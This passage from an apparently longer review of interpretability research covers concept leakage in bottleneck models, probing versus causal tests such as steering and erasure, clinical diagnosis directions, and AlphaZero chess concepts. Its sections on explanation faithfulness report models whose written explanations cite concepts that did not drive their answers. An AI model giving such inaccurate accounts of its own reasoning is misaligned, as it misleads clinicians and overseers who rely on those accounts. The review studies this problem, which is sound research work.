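A third approach penalises the extra information during training. Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, point out that the usual training requires each representation to predict its concept but does not stop it from holding other information. They add an information bottleneck, which penalises anything in the representation that can't be predicted from the true concept. For a yes-or-no concept, the penalty pulls the representation towards 3 when the concept is present and −3 when it is absent. In the fever example, this would push 0.9 and 0.8 towards the same value.

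To test this, they left some features off the concept list and measured how much of the uncertainty about those features the representations removed, beyond what the listed concepts explained. The table compares an ordinary bottleneck model with one that uses the strongest penalty.

| Dataset | Uncertainty removed: ordinary | Uncertainty removed: penalised | Task accuracy: ordinary | Task accuracy: penalised |
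|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPI3D (artificial objects) | 28.1% | 0.0% | 99.9% | 24.9% |
| Shapes3D (artificial objects) | 18.1% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 30.1% |
| CIFAR-10 (everyday photographs) | 18.5% | 17.6% | 73.8% | 70.5% |
| CUB (birds) | 3.8% | 2.4% | 77.6% | 73.5% |
| AwA2 (animals) | 1.4% | 0.7% | 91.1% | 88.7% |

The penalty removed all the measured leakage from the artificial images, but accuracy collapsed because the listed concepts contain little information about the answer. On CIFAR-10, the penalty removed very little leakage. Almudévar and colleagues argue that lower accuracy is not a flaw, because it shows that predictions rely less on unlisted information. Concept accuracy hardly changed, falling from 96.3% to 95.8% on the bird images.

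Their measure can miss leakage, however. With the weakest penalty on Shapes3D, it gave a figure of only 2.5%, yet the model identified the object's shape every time, compared with about 30% of the time for models that passed on hard concepts instead of scores. The scores must have carried information about the shape, but the measure tested only for the colours of the floor and wall.

A side channel instead gives the model a separate path for information that the concepts lack, which makes the model less likely to encode it in the concept scores. Espinosa Zarlenga's definition counts this as leakage, while Kalampalikis and colleagues make an exception for it. The information in a side channel at least isn't labelled as a concept such as "fever".

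On the clothing task, a side channel raised accuracy from 57.10% to 92.43%. The danger is that the model may then ignore its concepts. To discourage this, Kalampalikis and colleagues switched off the whole channel at random during training, and measured how much the predictions relied on concepts:

concept share = importance of concepts / (importance of concepts + importance of side channel)

Importance here means how much each source improves the predictions, averaged over cases where the other source is present or absent. Switching the side channel off more often raised the concepts' share of importance and made corrections to the concepts more effective. The side channel mainly helped distinguish items that the concepts could not, such as shirts and T-shirts. The researchers ask for a concept share above one half, which still allows the side channel to account for almost half of the importance.

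### Why an incomplete list invites leakage

A concept list is complete for a task if the input says nothing more about the label once the true concepts are known:

I(Y;X|C) ≈ 0

X stands for the input. If pain that worsens with exertion helps predict an emergency and nothing on the physicians' list captures it, the list is incomplete. A model restricted to the list cannot use that clue, no matter how well it detects the four symptoms.

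This problem doesn't show up in the usual version of the bird dataset, where each species has its own fixed profile of attributes, so the list is complete by design. Experts rarely have a complete list, partly because they may not know in advance which concepts will matter.

Espinosa Zarlenga concludes that useful models will often need some leakage. If the list is incomplete and the model must still be accurate, the missing information has to reach the prediction somehow. He calls this leakage benign if it meets two conditions:

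- **Sufficiency:** the model keeps all the information about the label that the true concepts lack.
- **Localisation:** what a listed concept says about the label stays in the part of the representation that a correction changes.

The fever score fails the second condition because one number holds both the fever and the need for a scan. When a doctor confirms the fever and sets the score to 1, the information about the scan disappears. In a model with a well-trained side channel, the same correction would leave that information intact.

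To encourage benign leakage, he adds a second task loss in training. It measures the model's error when every listed concept is set to its true value, so the model must learn to use corrected concepts together with any other information it has. He proves that minimising this loss achieves sufficiency under idealised assumptions. He only hypothesises that it also encourages localisation, because relying on the corrected values is simpler than storing the same information elsewhere.

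### The evidence for benign leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga made the bird list incomplete by keeping only seven of its 28 attribute groups, which left 22 concepts for 200 species. He then compared a strict model, whose second half learned from true concepts, with one that had 500 extra activations as a side channel. The last row shows how many of the five most heavily weighted inputs for each species matched those of the strict model. The strict model's own figure comes from a second training run.

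| | Strict model | Side channel and extra loss |
|---|---|---|
| Species accuracy | 47.61% | 73.31% |
| Average concept AUC | 0.939 | 0.937 |
| Top five inputs shared with the strict model | 4.45 | 4.31 |

The leaky model was far more accurate and detected the concepts almost equally well. Correcting its concepts raised its accuracy further. Without the extra loss, several leaky designs gained nothing from corrections when the concept list was incomplete, and the side-channel model shared on average only 2.01 of its top five inputs with the strict model. When the list was complete, all the leaky designs gained at least a little from corrections.

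In another test, he took an ordinary network and treated 22 of its units as concept scores. He trained it with the extra loss but never directly rewarded it for predicting concepts. The units still came to track the concepts, with an average AUC of 0.808.

The extra loss also helped on four other image tasks, with exceptions. For one task with about 20 images per class, he randomly switched off 75% of the side-channel activations during training to discourage memorisation. When he used only nine of the 85 attributes in an animal dataset, some models without a side channel beat the strict model at first but became less accurate as he corrected their concepts. The same would happen with the fever score, because a correction overwrites the extra information.

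These results show that a model can leak heavily and still respond well to corrections. The match between the top five inputs is weaker evidence that it reasons like the strict model, because hundreds of small weights can add up to a large effect. The side-channel activations also have no fixed scale, so a small weight can multiply a large number. The accuracy gap of about 26 points suggests that the side channel matters a great deal. Measuring the concept share, for example, would have tested this more directly.

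### The case against leakage

Skirzyński and colleagues tested what happens when a correction overwrites leaked information. For robots whose predicted type was sensitive to the concepts, they replaced the model's graded scores with its own yes-or-no answers, so no concept changed from present to absent or the reverse. With three machine-made concept sets, the standard bottleneck still lost 5.2 to 11.3 percentage points of accuracy on those robots. Using the true answers instead caused a similar loss of 5.2 to 14.7 points, so most of the loss came from replacing the scores rather than from the new concept values. Some of it may have occurred because the replacements were unusually high or low scores that the model had rarely received. With the concepts that determined the robots' types, the model's own answers left accuracy unchanged and the true ones raised it by 25.4 points.

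A separate side channel avoids this overwriting but can make the model count the same symptom twice. Suppose the triage model misses a fever, but its side channel detects the word "shivering" and raises the urgency to compensate. If a doctor then corrects the fever score, the model raises the urgency again.

*Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026) proves that the two conditions for benign leakage do not rule out harm. Even when localisation holds exactly and sufficiency falls short by an arbitrarily small amount, correcting a concept can increase the average squared error by an arbitrarily large amount. The proof constructs such cases but doesn't show how common they are. Espinosa Zarlenga, a co-author, had already acknowledged that the conditions alone do not guarantee useful corrections, because much depends on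 how the second half of the model uses the information.

The same work identifies a practical gap in his extra loss, which covers only the case where every concept is correct. A busy doctor will check two or three scores. If the model has missed a fever and wrongly detected a stiff neck, the two errors may cancel in its urgency estimate, and correcting only the neck would make that estimate too low. This can happen to an individual patient even without leakage. In their experiments, Verghese and colleagues found that incomplete concept lists were associated with more harm and that the extra loss did not reliably prevent harm from partial corrections. Penalizing the model whenever one more correction increased its error made such harm much rarer and smaller, without reducing accuracy.

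Critics object that a doctor who reads a leaky model's concept scores cannot reconstruct how it reached its prediction. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that this is true of any model with an incomplete concept list, and that a partial explanation is still useful. This reply overlooks that a strict model's concept values fully determine its prediction, even if the prediction is often wrong because the list lacks something. In a leaky model, two patients with identical symptoms can get different predictions, and the named concepts don't explain why.

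How much leakage matters depends on the purpose. A hospital that mainly wants accurate predictions could reasonably accept a separate side channel, provided it tests the effect of correcting a few concept scores. Someone who wants to know whether a model relies on the physicians' list has a much stronger reason to object, especially if the extra information is hidden inside a score labelled "fever".

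Leaked information may stop helping when new cases differ from the training data. The robots in one of Skirzyński's experiments had ten types of foot, five pointed and five flat, but only six appeared in training. The concept list named those six and had no general entry for pointed feet. In four training runs, the concept embedding model correctly classified 90% to 91% of robots with familiar feet, but only 71% to 83% of those with new feet.

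The model encoded information about the new feet, since a probe trained on robots with those feet could tell pointed from flat at least 99% of the time. A probe trained on the familiar types was between 30% and 90% accurate on the new ones, which suggests that the model encoded them differently. The standard bottleneck had no advantage, as it classified only 77% of the robots with new feet correctly even after Skirzyński and colleagues had corrected every listed concept. In this experiment, the shift mostly removed the benefit of the extra information without making it a disadvantage.

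Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that leakage may severely weaken corrections when the data shift and may help a model learn shortcuts. He sets shortcuts aside because they affect neural networks in general. This is a fair defence of bottleneck models against other designs, but a clinic choosing a model would still have to test for shortcuts.

### What carries over to probes on ordinary models

An ordinary language model has no concept bottleneck and isn't designed to base its answers only on listed concepts. Its activations have to carry far more information than any expert's list covers, so finding extra information in them doesn't indicate a fault.

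The problem returns when researchers treat a probe's output as a measurement of a single concept. Suppose a probe's fever score correlates with the triage model's answers. The model may be using fever, or it may be using something else the score reflects, such as how frightened the patient sounds. Researchers can check by looking separately at patients with and without a fever. If the score still predicts the model's answers within each group, it contains information beyond whether the patient has a fever. That information could be legitimate, such as how high the temperature is, so the physicians should look at the cases with unusually high and low scores.

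Completeness can also be measured against the model's answers instead of the correct ones. Researchers can train a flexible classifier to predict the triage model's answers from the physicians' true concept labels, and compare it with a classifier that also takes the whole message as input. If adding the message substantially improves the predictions, the model's answers depend on something the labels don't capture. The physicians' list could be complete for deciding who needs urgent care but incomplete as a description of what this model does.

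The remedies for leakage transfer less well to probing. Turning a probe's score into a yes or no changes what researchers read but not how the model computes. Adding an information bottleneck or an extra training loss does change the computation, but it also produces a new model, so researchers learn little about the one they meant to study.

Localisation still matters when researchers change activations. If the fever direction also carries information about a stiff neck, moving along it alters both, and researchers cannot attribute the effect on the triage answer to fever alone. Espinosa Zarlenga compares localisation with the aim of sparse autoencoder research, which is to find features that each respond to a single concept. In his view, steering with such a feature already relies on benign leakage, because the rest of the activations still carry everything else the model needs.

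## Does the model use the concept or only encode it?

Even a direction that carries nothing except neck stiffness can be idle, meaning that researchers can read the concept from it but the model's output doesn't depend on it. Suppose one activation in the triage model is 1 when a message describes sudden onset and 0 otherwise, a second does the same for neck stiffness, and

urgency = 2 × onset activation

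A probe on the second activation would detect neck stiffness perfectly, but no change to that activation could affect the urgency score.

A language model can carry a lot of information it isn't using, because each layer adds its result to a running total instead of replacing it. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* that a concept can therefore stay readable many layers after the model computed it.

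*Amnesic Probing* (2020) removed properties such as part of speech from a language model's activations and measured how much its word predictions worsened. It found that a high probe score did not mean the model used the property.

*Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Ye, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports an extreme case in which a probe on Gemma 2 9B read the depth of nested brackets with 82% accuracy, while the model solved none of the bracket problems. But the worked solutions state the depth at every step, and the probe read the activations at the end of each step, so it may have picked up a number the model had just processed rather than a depth the model had computed.

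### Three tests of use

To test for use, researchers change something and see whether the output changes too.

| Test | If the output changes | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Add the direction to the activations | Later layers can respond to it, perhaps only at unnatural strengths | The concept may be idle, or the layer, strength or direction may be wrong |
| Erase the direction | The model relied on something along it, which may include other information | The concept may be idle, or the model may hold a second copy |
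| Change the concept in the input | The output depends on the edited words, by whatever route | Another sign may already have settled the answer |

Steering adds a direction v to the activations h, giving h + αv, where α sets the strength. This can produce effects that never occur in normal operation. Suppose urgency rises only when the neck-stiffness activation exceeds 3, but real messages never push it above 1. Adding 5 would make the model send every patient to the emergency department, even though the activation has no influence on its real decisions. Researchers should therefore compare α with the difference in activation between real messages with and without the concept.

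If steering has no effect, the problem may be the choice of direction. A direction that predicts a concept well may not be the one that changes the model most, as *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) notes. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) restricted probes to the parts of activation space that most affect later layers. These probes steered much better than ordinary ones and detected concepts almost as well, so the ordinary probes must have included components that predict the concept but have little effect on the model. A layer may also hold the information in a form that needs nonlinear processing before it lines up with the output, in which case steering is unlikely to work, according to *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026).

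Erasing removes whatever part of the activations lies along the direction w, scaled to length 1:

new h = h − (h · w) w

Erasing the direction w = (1,0) from h = (3,4) gives (0,4). If the first activation is usually 3 for patients with a stiff neck and 1 for the rest, then 0 is itself unusual, and setting the activation to the average of 2 would disturb the model less. Erasure also removes anything else that shares the direction, so researchers need to know how much damage erasing random directions does.

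An erasure test can miss a concept that the model uses. If urgency equals the larger of two activations that both track neck stiffness, erasing one of them leaves urgency unchanged. To guard against this, researchers commonly train a new probe after each erasure and keep erasing until no linear probe can find the concept.

Changing the input avoids unnatural activations. A physician deletes the sentence about the stiff neck and sees whether the urgency falls. If it does, the output depends on something in that sentence, but the effect may not run through the direction that the probe found. Researchers can run the same test on images, for example by editing photographs of skin lesions.

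Activation patching combines an input change with a change to the activations. Suppose the original message gets an urgency of 0.9 and the version without the stiff neck gets 0.5. Researchers run the second version again, but set the neck-stiffness direction to its value from the first. If the urgency rises to 0.8, then

share of the effect = (0.8 − 0.5) / (0.9 − 0.5) = 0.75

so that direction alone can reproduce three-quarters of the effect. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability methods, explains that patching tests whether the information found by a probe is sufficient to produce the behaviour, while erasure tests whether removing it matters.

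### Clinical concept centers

Vaidyanathan and colleagues applied the steering test to 11 openly available models. They took 8,617 discharge summaries from a hospital database and labelled each with the ICD chapter of its main diagnosis. The 17 chapters are broad categories such as circulatory or respiratory disease. One half of the notes served to find directions and choose settings, and the other half to measure the results. The two largest sizes of model, 27 and 30 billion parameters, used about half as many notes. (The printed chapter counts add up to 9,217, so at least one figure is wrong.)

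A note's chapter was easy to identify from the activations. The best single sparse-autoencoder feature separated a chapter's notes from the rest with an AUC of 0.80 to 0.92 in the five Qwen models and 0.70 to 0.90 in the six Gemma models. A logistic probe using all the activations reached 0.90 to 0.93 in 10 of the 11 models.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues argue that the features respond to the clinical story and not just to disease names. In the Qwen models, all of a chapter's ten best features were active on its full notes, but only 2.0 to 2.7 on average were active on the bare name of a diagnosis. This comparison is weak because a name gives a feature only a few words to respond to. Full notes from a neighbouring chapter are a better control. They activated only 0.3 to 0.6 of the ten, so the features are specific to their chapter. But the notes kept their "Discharge Diagnosis" section, so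 the models may have needed little more than the stated diagnosis.

For the steering test, each model had to choose the correct chapter from 17 lettered options. The researchers added the direction for the correct chapter, built from average sparse codes, at the last token. They tried every layer and several strengths, and chose the best combination on the first half of the notes. Four controls were meant to rule out other explanations:

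- **Shuffled labels:** they assigned chapters to notes at random and repeated the search for directions, in case the procedure produces useful directions without real diagnoses.
- **Wrong chapter:** they added the direction for a different chapter, in case any push towards medical content helps.
- **Random direction:** they added a random vector of the same length, in case any disturbance has this effect.
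- **Output vocabulary:** a model scores each possible next token by comparing its final activations with a vector for that token. They added the vector for the correct letter, in case the chapter direction was only a disguised version of it.

The table shows how steering changed the probability of the correct letter. The last column subtracts the effect of random directions. For three of the Qwen models, the researchers measured the values in that column at slightly different settings.

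| Model | Layer | Probability before | Change in percentage points (95% interval) | Change beyond random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 23 | 37.6% | +6.85 (6.52 to 7.19) | +4.4 |
| Qwen3.5-9B-Base | 19 | 46.5% | +5.15 (4.75 to 5.55) | +3.3 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base | 32 | 42.2% | +6.92 (6.45 to 7.39) | +9.4 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 54 | 58.1% | +4.06 (3.64 to 4.47) | +5.7 |
| II-Medical-8B (Qwen family) | 24 | 11.1% | +7.80 (6.95 to 8.67) | +6.4 |
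| Gemma-3-4B-pt | 8 | 9.9% | +0.58 (0.53 to 0.62) | +4.1 |
| Gemma-3-4B-it | 8 | 44.3% | +1.54 (1.15 to 1.94) | +1.1 |
| MedGemma-4B-it | 6 | 48.3% | +0.57 (0.30 to 0.84) | −0.3 |
| Gemma-3-27B-pt | 5 | 32.1% | +0.15 (−0.05 to 0.36) | +3.3 |
| Gemma-3-27B-it | 2 | 55.3% | +0.14 (−0.05 to 0.36) | 0.0 |
| MedGemma-27B-text-it | 11 | 49.6% | +1.93 (1.54 to 2.31) | +2.5 |

The chapter directions were almost at right angles to the vectors for the answer letters, and adding the letter vectors did not reproduce the effect. Subtracting a chapter's direction lowered the probability of the correct letter. The published results include no steering figure for shuffled labels, and they include the effect of the wrong chapter only for a later free-text experiment.

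The Qwen results are solid evidence that these models respond to the chapter directions, but the claim that all 11 models use them causally is too strong. Four of the six Gemma effects are below one percentage point, and two of those have intervals that include zero. In MedGemma-4B, random directions raised the probability of the correct answer slightly more than the chapter direction did. The last column also overstates the effect in the two "pt" models. In Gemma-3-27B-pt, for example, the chapter direction barely raised the probability, but random directions lowered it by 3.2 points, so subtracting their effect gives a gain of 3.3 points.

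The pushes may have been too weak for Gemma. At the layers used in the free-text experiment, the typical difference between chapters has a length of 667 in Gemma-3-4B-it and 18 in Qwen3-8B. The highest strength tested, 100, is only 15% of the typical difference in Gemma-3-4B-it, while the strength of 30 chosen for Qwen3-8B is about 1.7 times the typical difference in that model. So the weak Gemma results don't show that these models ignore the chapters, and the Qwen results may depend on pushes larger than real notes produce.

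The choice of direction also mattered. In Qwen3-8B at layer 25, a push of 30 along the direction built from sparse codes raised the correct answer by 3.8 points, but the same push along an ordinary difference of means lowered it by 0.5. Researchers who tried only the second direction could have concluded that the model does not use the chapters.

### Where a concept can be read and where it can be steered

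Probes could identify the chapter almost equally well at every depth, but steering worked much better at some layers than at others. In Qwen3-8B, at the layers where probes did best, the probability of the correct letter varied by only 2.2 percentage points across steering strengths. At earlier layers where probes did almost as well, it varied by 28.3 points. The best layers for steering in the Qwen models were about 60% to 85% of the way through the network. The layer where a probe works best is therefore a poor guide to where an intervention will work.

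Vaidyanathan and colleagues suggest that steering works best where the model is turning its computation into a response. The Gemma models don't fit this account, because their best layers all lie in roughly the first quarter of the network. Activations tend to grow with depth, so a push of fixed size is relatively stronger in early layers. The limit of 100 may therefore have favoured those layers.

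II-Medical-8B shows that a readable concept can fail to reach the output. Its activations separated the chapters clearly, but it gave the same letter for about 98% of the notes. Steering raised the probability of the correct letter from 0.062 to 0.135.

### What the chapter results say about reasoning

In the main test, the researchers always steered the model towards the correct chapter, which gave it a hint. The same applies to the test in which three models wrote their own diagnoses for 1,624 notes. Steering towards the correct chapter produced 1.1 to 2.3 more correct diagnoses per hundred, steering towards the wrong chapter made the results worse, and steering in a random direction did not help. This shows that the models respond specifically to the chapter directions. It is weaker evidence that they rely on those directions when nobody supplies the answer. The drop after subtracting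 a direction is more relevant to that question.

A diagnostic chapter is also closer to a topic than to a step of reasoning. Notes about migraine and notes about meningitis may share much of their neurological vocabulary, and a direction for neurology would not show whether the model used the mention of a stiff neck to tell them apart. The method could work for finer concepts, but someone would have to label them first.

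The researchers also tested whether these directions predict which answers clinicians prefer. Qwen3.5-27B answered bone and joint questions in three ways: with no assigned role, as a specialist in the right field, and as a specialist in another field. Two raters, a senior orthopaedic resident and a medical student, compared the answers without knowing which was which. The researchers predicted beforehand that the raters would prefer whichever answer had activated the musculoskeletal direction more strongly.

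The raters made 228 judgements on 38 cases, and 34 of the judgements were ties. The predictions matched 55.7% of the remaining 194, which is compatible with chance (p = 0.13). Agreement rose to 66% in the half with the largest differences in activation and to 76% (38 of 50) in the top quarter. The resident agreed with the predictions 53.5% of the time and the student 57.9%.

The rise is suggestive, but the analysis plan did not list a split by the size of the difference. The judgements are not independent, because both raters saw the same answers and each case appears in three comparisons. The reported p-values for the top half and top quarter are therefore probably too small. The direction may mostly have measured whether an answer stayed on topic. For example, when told to act as a blood specialist, the model brought blood disorders into a question about knee replacement, and a rater marked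 the answer down. In the comparison between no role and the right specialty, where both answers should be on topic, the prediction was correct only 48.4% of the time.

### Failures that could be read but not corrected

Liu (2026), in *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, tried to correct a model's mistakes using a signal that a probe can read. Llama 3.1 8B answered each medical exam question ten times. Liu called an error "overthinking" if the model got the same question right in at least six of the ten attempts. A probe distinguished these errors from other errors with 71.6% accuracy. The signal is weak, because always guessing the more common type would score 66.7%, and the probe caught only 34% of the overthinking errors.

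Liu then tested 29 ways of adding fixed directions on up to 1,273 new questions, and none reliably improved accuracy. Directions aimed at particular types of error changed accuracy by −0.2 percentage points (95% interval −2.8 to +2.4). A direction common to all the error types lowered it by 12.1 points. The steering did affect the model, since 38% to 56% of the answers changed in the conditions Liu examined in full. As a positive control, the same code successfully steered the model's refusals.

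Erasing the overthinking direction lowered accuracy by 3.6 points, while erasing ten random directions raised it by 0.3 on average. The direction therefore had some effect on the answers, even though steering along it did not help. Liu suggests that the direction may overlap with computations needed for correct reasoning or may be part of them, but the data cannot distinguish between these explanations. The result also depends on the erasure method. A second version lowered accuracy by 2.1 points, which was not statistically significant. Contrary to the abstract, Liu did not test the full version of LEACE, a standard erasure method.

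A small neural network trained to edit the activations raised accuracy by 2.8 points, correcting 140 wrong answers and making 104 correct ones wrong. The negative result therefore applies to fixed linear changes to the activations, not to every intervention. Liu also used the readable signal to filter answers, withholding the 40% that a correctness probe rated least reliable. Accuracy on the rest was 72.3%, a gain of 5.5 points.

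These findings are compatible with the Qwen results. A chapter direction indicates which answer is right, while a direction for overthinking indicates at most that something has gone wrong, without indicating which of the other options to choose. Overthinking is also a pattern of failure rather than a concept a physician would list as grounds for a diagnosis.

### The features behind a probe and behind the next token

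Palit and colleagues replaced parts of Gemma 2 2B with sparse features. For a given prompt, they identified one set of features that contributed most to a probe's score and another that contributed most to the next token the model generated. Then they removed the features that appeared only in the first set, only in the second, or in both.

| Concept | Normal probe score | Score without probe-only features | Score without output-only features | Next token changed: probe-only | Next token changed: output-only | Next token changed: shared |
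|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 102.5 | 41.3 | 101.8 | 0% | 100% | 38% |
| Sentiment | 28.3 | −12.1 | 28.7 | 0% | 100% | 30% |
| Reasoning | −21.4 | −16.4 | −20.9 | 0% | 92% | 17% |
| Truthfulness | 41.9 | 29.8 | 41.8 | 25% | 100% | 67% |

For toxicity and sentiment, researchers could remove much of what the probe detects without changing the next token. This worked less well for truthfulness. In a smaller model, Llama 3.2 1B, the truthfulness probe was only 55.2% accurate at the layer they studied, so the test provides little evidence in that case.

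The features behind the probe and the output seem to overlap considerably, although Palit and colleagues describe them as largely non-overlapping. In their counts for toxicity, about 190 features served only the probe and about 166 served both, so nearly half of the features behind the probe were shared. The proportion was even larger for reasoning and truthfulness. Removing the shared features changed the next token in 17% to 67% of cases.

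Part of the separation follows from the design, because features that contribute strongly to the next token belong to the output set by definition. Removing the others should therefore usually leave that token unchanged. A toxic passage might still affect the reply ten tokens later, for example by leading to a refusal. Removing hundreds of output-only features could also damage the model in general, and removing the same number of random features would help measure this. The experiment shows that a probe's score can fall a long way without changing the next token, but the model may still use the concept.

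### Naming a concept and using it

A model's written explanation may mention neck stiffness when that sign had no effect on the triage decision, or leave out a sign that did affect it. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026) tested whether the concepts that clinical models cited in their explanations drove their answers. Only 19.2% of 156 cited symptoms did. Anatomical concepts had the highest rate, at 31.8% of 170.

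Researchers can damage the written reasoning and see whether the answer depends on it. Ye and colleagues put an error into one step, cut off the later steps, and measured how far the correct answer's score remained above the best wrong one:

loss = 100 × (lead with sound reasoning − lead with damaged reasoning) / |lead with sound reasoning|

On arithmetic problems, the loss was 96.7% for Llama 3.1 8B. On logic puzzles, it was 20.6% for Llama and −52.5% for Gemma 2 9B, so Gemma's lead grew by half when the reasoning was damaged. Gemma still answered 99% of the puzzles correctly. The researchers also cut off the later steps, so a large loss could come from the missing steps as well as the error.

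Bhan, Vittaut and colleagues (2026), in *NeuroFaith*, compare explanations with activations concept by concept. A second language model extracts the concepts named in an explanation, and the researchers then look for each of them inside the first model. The score is the share of named concepts that pass:

faithfulness = named concepts that pass the internal test / all named concepts

One experiment used questions with a hidden intermediate step. To name the country of the director of *Persona*, a model would normally have to identify Ingmar Bergman first. The researchers had a model describe its own activations in words and checked whether the description included the director. In another experiment, models sorted news articles and legal texts into categories and explained their choices. The researchers subtracted the direction for each named concept at increasing strengths and tested whether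 the probability of the model's answer changed steadily. The table covers only questions that the models answered correctly.

| Model | Explanation names the correct intermediate step | Correct step found in activations | Faithfulness on news | Faithfulness on legal texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 58.0% | 48.3% | 54.6% | 58.9% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 74.0% | 58.5% | 96.0% | 56.0% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 77.8% | 64.9% | 74.0% | 53.0% |
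| Mistral 7B | 70.2% | 52.9% | 86.6% | 94.8% |

All four models named the correct intermediate step more often than the researchers could find it in their activations. A model may have learned a direct link from the film to the country and supplied the director only when asked to explain. But the method may also have missed the director, and finding a name in the activations would show only that the model encodes it. The first experiment therefore compares what a model writes with what it encodes, while the second comes closer to testing use. (The printed formula counts a concept as important if subtracting it raises the probability of the answer, which looks like a sign error, so anyone repeating the test should check the code.)

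Bhan and colleagues found no steady improvement with size on the classification tasks. Their score covers only the concepts that an explanation names, so an explanation that gives one genuine reason and omits the decisive one would score 100%.

Researchers can use chess to check whether an explanation fits a particular decision. In *Do Chess Explanations Reflect Model Decisions?*, Parfenova (2026) had language models choose and explain moves in 200 endgame puzzles. Parfenova removed explicit mentions of the move from each explanation, then asked a model to infer the move from the position and the remaining text. GPT-4.1-mini recovered its own moves in 38% to 40% of cases and the correct moves in 6% to 9%. Two other models recovered GPT-4.1-mini's moves less than 10% of the time.

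In controls on 50 of the puzzles, Llama 3.3 70B recovered 4.7% of the moves from the position alone, 7.3% with the edited explanation and 68.0% with the original one. The edited explanations therefore added little, and most of the useful information in the originals was the move itself. The low figures were low partly because Llama sometimes produced no readable move, which happened in about half the cases when it saw only the position.

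Explanations that used expert vocabulary were not reliably better. In pawn endings, the generated move was recoverable in 54.8% of cases when the explanation mentioned an expected theme, such as promotion, and in 25.9% when it didn't. The difference in correct moves was smaller, at 14.0% with a theme and 11.1% without. In rook endings, moves were correct less often when the explanation mentioned an expected theme (9.2%) than when it didn't (14.3%). Parfenova counted words and did not check whether the theme applied to the position.

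Even irrelevant explanations affected the model's choices. Given only the position, Qwen2.5-32B ranked the correct move among its top three in 42% of the 50 puzzles. This fell to 26% when it was also given a brief explanation from a different puzzle. So text can influence a model's choice of move without describing how another model chose its move. The study tests behaviour, so it doesn't show which chess concepts the explaining model used internally. Current models are also much stronger than the ones it tested.

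To compare explanations with use, the headache clinic would have to test every sign on its list, including those the model's explanations omit. Suppose 100 messages describe a stiff neck, and the model's explanation mentions it in 80. Removing the sign lowers the model's urgency rating in 50 messages, including 45 of those 80. The model therefore named the sign in 35 messages where removing it had no detectable effect, and didn't name it in five where removing it lowered the rating. In some of the 35, another sign may have been enough to make the patient urgent, so the clinic should repeat the test on messages where neck stiffness is the only warning sign.

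Patching the neck-stiffness direction in the same messages would then show how much of the effect is mediated by the model's representation of the sign. The review *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) found no clinical study that had traced effects through internal representations in this way or measured how far those representations diverge from the written reasoning.

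## What do domains with exactly defined concepts show?

Suppose a probe for neck stiffness performs poorly on the triage model. The physicians may have labelled the messages inconsistently, the probe may be too simple to detect the symptom in the form the model encodes it, or the model may not encode it at all. These explanations are hard to tell apart in medicine because experts disagree about labels and nobody knows the complete rule for who needs urgent care.

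In some domains, researchers can rule out inconsistent labels or an incomplete concept list as explanations for a probe's results. A program can compute whether White can capture Black's queen, and it will give the same answer every time. When researchers invent a benefit scheme, they know the whole rule, so they can list all its conditions. Exact computation doesn't guarantee a complete list, because a program can compute a chess concept exactly even if the concept is a poor guide to who is winning.

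### Chess concepts written as code

AlphaZero is a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, without any human games. Its neural network estimates the result from a given position and assigns a probability to each move, and a search procedure uses both to look ahead. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) looked for human concepts in the network alone. Most of their high-level concepts came from Stockfish 8, a chess engine with a hand-written evaluation function that adds up terms such as material, mobility, king safety and threats. The researchers also programmed 116 more specific concepts, including forks, pins and contested files.

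They computed every concept for positions from about 100,000 human games, and used up to 100,000 positions to fit each probe and 30,000 to test it. The network has 20 blocks of layers with 16,384 activations at the end of each, so the researchers used sparse probes, which may draw on only a small share of the activations. For a concept with a numerical value c, fitting minimises

average of (w · h + b − c)² + λ × sum of the absolute weights

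The second term drives most of the weights to zero, and a larger λ leaves fewer of them. The score is

r² = 1 − sum of (c − prediction)² / sum of (c − average c)²

which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a probe that always predicts the average. McGrath and colleagues fitted a probe for every concept at every block, and repeated this for versions of the network saved over a million training steps. They could therefore chart when a concept became readable and where. As controls, they fitted the same probes to the raw board encoding and to random numbers in place of a concept.

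Many concepts became readable around training step 32,000. Stockfish's total score was almost unreadable until step 16,000, but from step 64,000 a probe after ten blocks predicted it with an r² above 0.75. The probe for whether the opponent threatens checkmate kept improving all the way through the network, which suggests that the network computes some of the opponent's possible replies. A second training run gave similar charts.

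The researchers also predicted the network's estimate of the result directly from the concept values. Material began to matter in these predictions at about step 16,000, and king safety, threats and mobility from about step 32,000. Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and co-author, found a similar order before seeing these results. He compared games between successive versions and thought the version from step 32,000 beat its predecessor because it handled material better, and the one from step 64,000 was stronger mainly in king safety. Neither analysis tests whether the network uses the concepts, and even exactly defined concepts can be hard to change one at a time. For example, if a queen is pinned to its king, nobody can rule out its capture without also changing whether the king is in check.

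### Three reasons for a low score

Some of the probes failed. The number of pawns on squares of the same colour as a bishop was hard to read at every block, and a disproportionate share of the other failures also involved pawns. McGrath and colleagues suspect that the probe is at fault, because there are more pawns than other pieces and a probe limited to a few activations cannot take account of all the squares they might occupy.

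In other cases the list was at fault. The researchers examined the roughly 15 positions, the worst 0.05% of the test set, where the probe for Stockfish's total score was furthest off. In 12 of them the probe rated White's position higher than Stockfish did, and in all 12 White could take Black's queen, often without giving up anything in return. Stockfish's evaluation function can ignore such a capture because the engine's search plays out exchanges before it relies on the score. AlphaZero's search may stop halfway through an exchange, so its network has to take the capture into account. The labels were exact values of Stockfish's function, but in these positions that function is a poor measure of who stands better. Twelve positions is a small sample, although they came from the first combination of concept, layer and training step that the researchers tried.

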